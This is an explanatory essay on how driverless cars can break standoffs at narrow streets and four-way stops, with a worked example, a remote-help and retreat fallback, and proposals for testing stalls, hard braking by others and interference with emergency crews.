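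For random waiting times to work, they have to be further apart than the time a car needs to notice that the other has moved. The random numbers also have to be independent, because two cars that start from the same seed will pick the same waiting time on every attempt. Ties become more likely with more cars. With three cars and four waiting times, two or more cars tie for the shortest wait in about 34% of attempts.

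When two cars meet in a narrow street, deciding which goes first is not enough, because the other may have to reverse. It makes sense for the car with more room behind it to reverse, and to choose at random only if they have equal room. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a clip from November 2024 in which two Waymos were stuck behind a delivery van, facing another Waymo with a fourth behind it. The car at the back of one of the lines would have had to reverse first.

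Both cars must also follow the same tie-breaking rule. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that in November 2026, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos. Waymo can add a tie-breaking rule to all its cars with an update, but a rule that also covers Tesla's would need a standard or an agreement between the companies.

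A human driver hasn't agreed to a system of random delays. If the car waits because it randomly chose a three-second delay, she may think it is yielding and pull out just as the delay ends. She can't see the timer, and if she did notice a pattern, she could go sooner. A random delay can still help a little when the car and a human keep starting at the same moment, because it breaks the rhythm. But the car should use the delay only to choose when to look again, and then decide whether to go based on how the human is moving.

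### The four-way stop from start to finish

A self-driving car arrives first at a four-way stop. It starts to pull out, detects a human driver rolling forward from the right, and brakes. The driver brakes too. The times below are only examples.

After three seconds without movement, the car classifies the encounter as stalled. It has recorded that it arrived first and that it and the other road user have each started moving once. It checks for sirens, cars approaching from behind and pedestrians in front of it. It detects none of these, so it can wait a little longer.

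She stopped last time, so the car claims priority by rolling forward at 1 m/s for one second, which is far enough for her to see. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², it could stop in about 60 centimetres. If she stays where she is, the car keeps going, and the standoff ends after about four seconds.

If the other road user starts to move, the car stops and lets her go first. It must then stay still long enough for her to believe that it is yielding, perhaps five seconds. The right-of-way game has two stable outcomes, either she goes first or the car does, and neither side loses much in either case. If the car is in her way and the road behind it is clear, it also backs up a metre to show her that it isn't about to try again.

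She may still not move, because she is looking for an address or has decided never to trust a robotaxi. After ten seconds, the car sends a request to a remote helper, who might notice that she has switched on her hazard lights. The car keeps watching her while it waits for an answer, and cancels the request if she leaves.

If the human still hasn't answered after another 20 seconds, the car no longer tries to go straight ahead. She is on its right, so a right turn doesn't cross her path. The car turns right once that road is clear and takes another route. This frees the junction and delays the passenger by a minute or two. If she were on the car's left, the same turn could take it into her path, so it might have to reverse or pull over instead.

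If an ambulance comes up behind the car at any point, the car abandons this sequence. It turns right at once if the turn is clear, even if the other driver was about to give way.

### How to test the fallback

The street trial that compares two versions of a car's software could also test the fallback. It could start by measuring how many encounters per 1,000 stall and how many of those the car clears by itself. Cities have had much less data than this. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counted almost 600 reports of unexpected stops since driverless operations began, and said this was likely a fraction of the total. Waymo and its rival Cruise did not disclose their counts.

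How long stalls last matters as much as how many there are, and the worst cases can be lost in an average. If 99 stalls last 10 seconds each and one lasts 50 minutes, the median is 10 seconds and the average is about 40 seconds. Both figures seem tolerable, so companies should also report the longest stalls and whom they held up.

A car could get through every junction quickly by forcing its way in. Researchers therefore also need to count how often other people brake hard, for example at more than 4 m/s², in the ten seconds after the car claims priority, and compare that with the count for human-driven cars at the same junctions. The car's sensors may miss a driver who brakes two vehicles back, so some junctions would need a roadside camera.

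The test should also record false alarms. If the car mistakes a queue at a school gate for a standoff, it may roll towards people who are waiting properly.

A retreat that works for one car may fail when a hundred cars try it at once, because the kerb fills up or they all turn into the same side street. Testing one car at a time will not show this, but engineers could simulate a blackout in which 100 cars have to get out of the way without remote help. The simulation should measure how many other vehicles each stalled car traps and how long an ambulance takes to cross the area.

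Emergency scenes need real people as well. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). On the night of the Austin shooting, firefighters reported four or five Waymos queued at one junction, with ambulances stuck behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that crews tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief, told the city that his department had offered to set up hose lines, junctions and hand signals for Waymo to practise with, but that the company had "yet to take us up on that".
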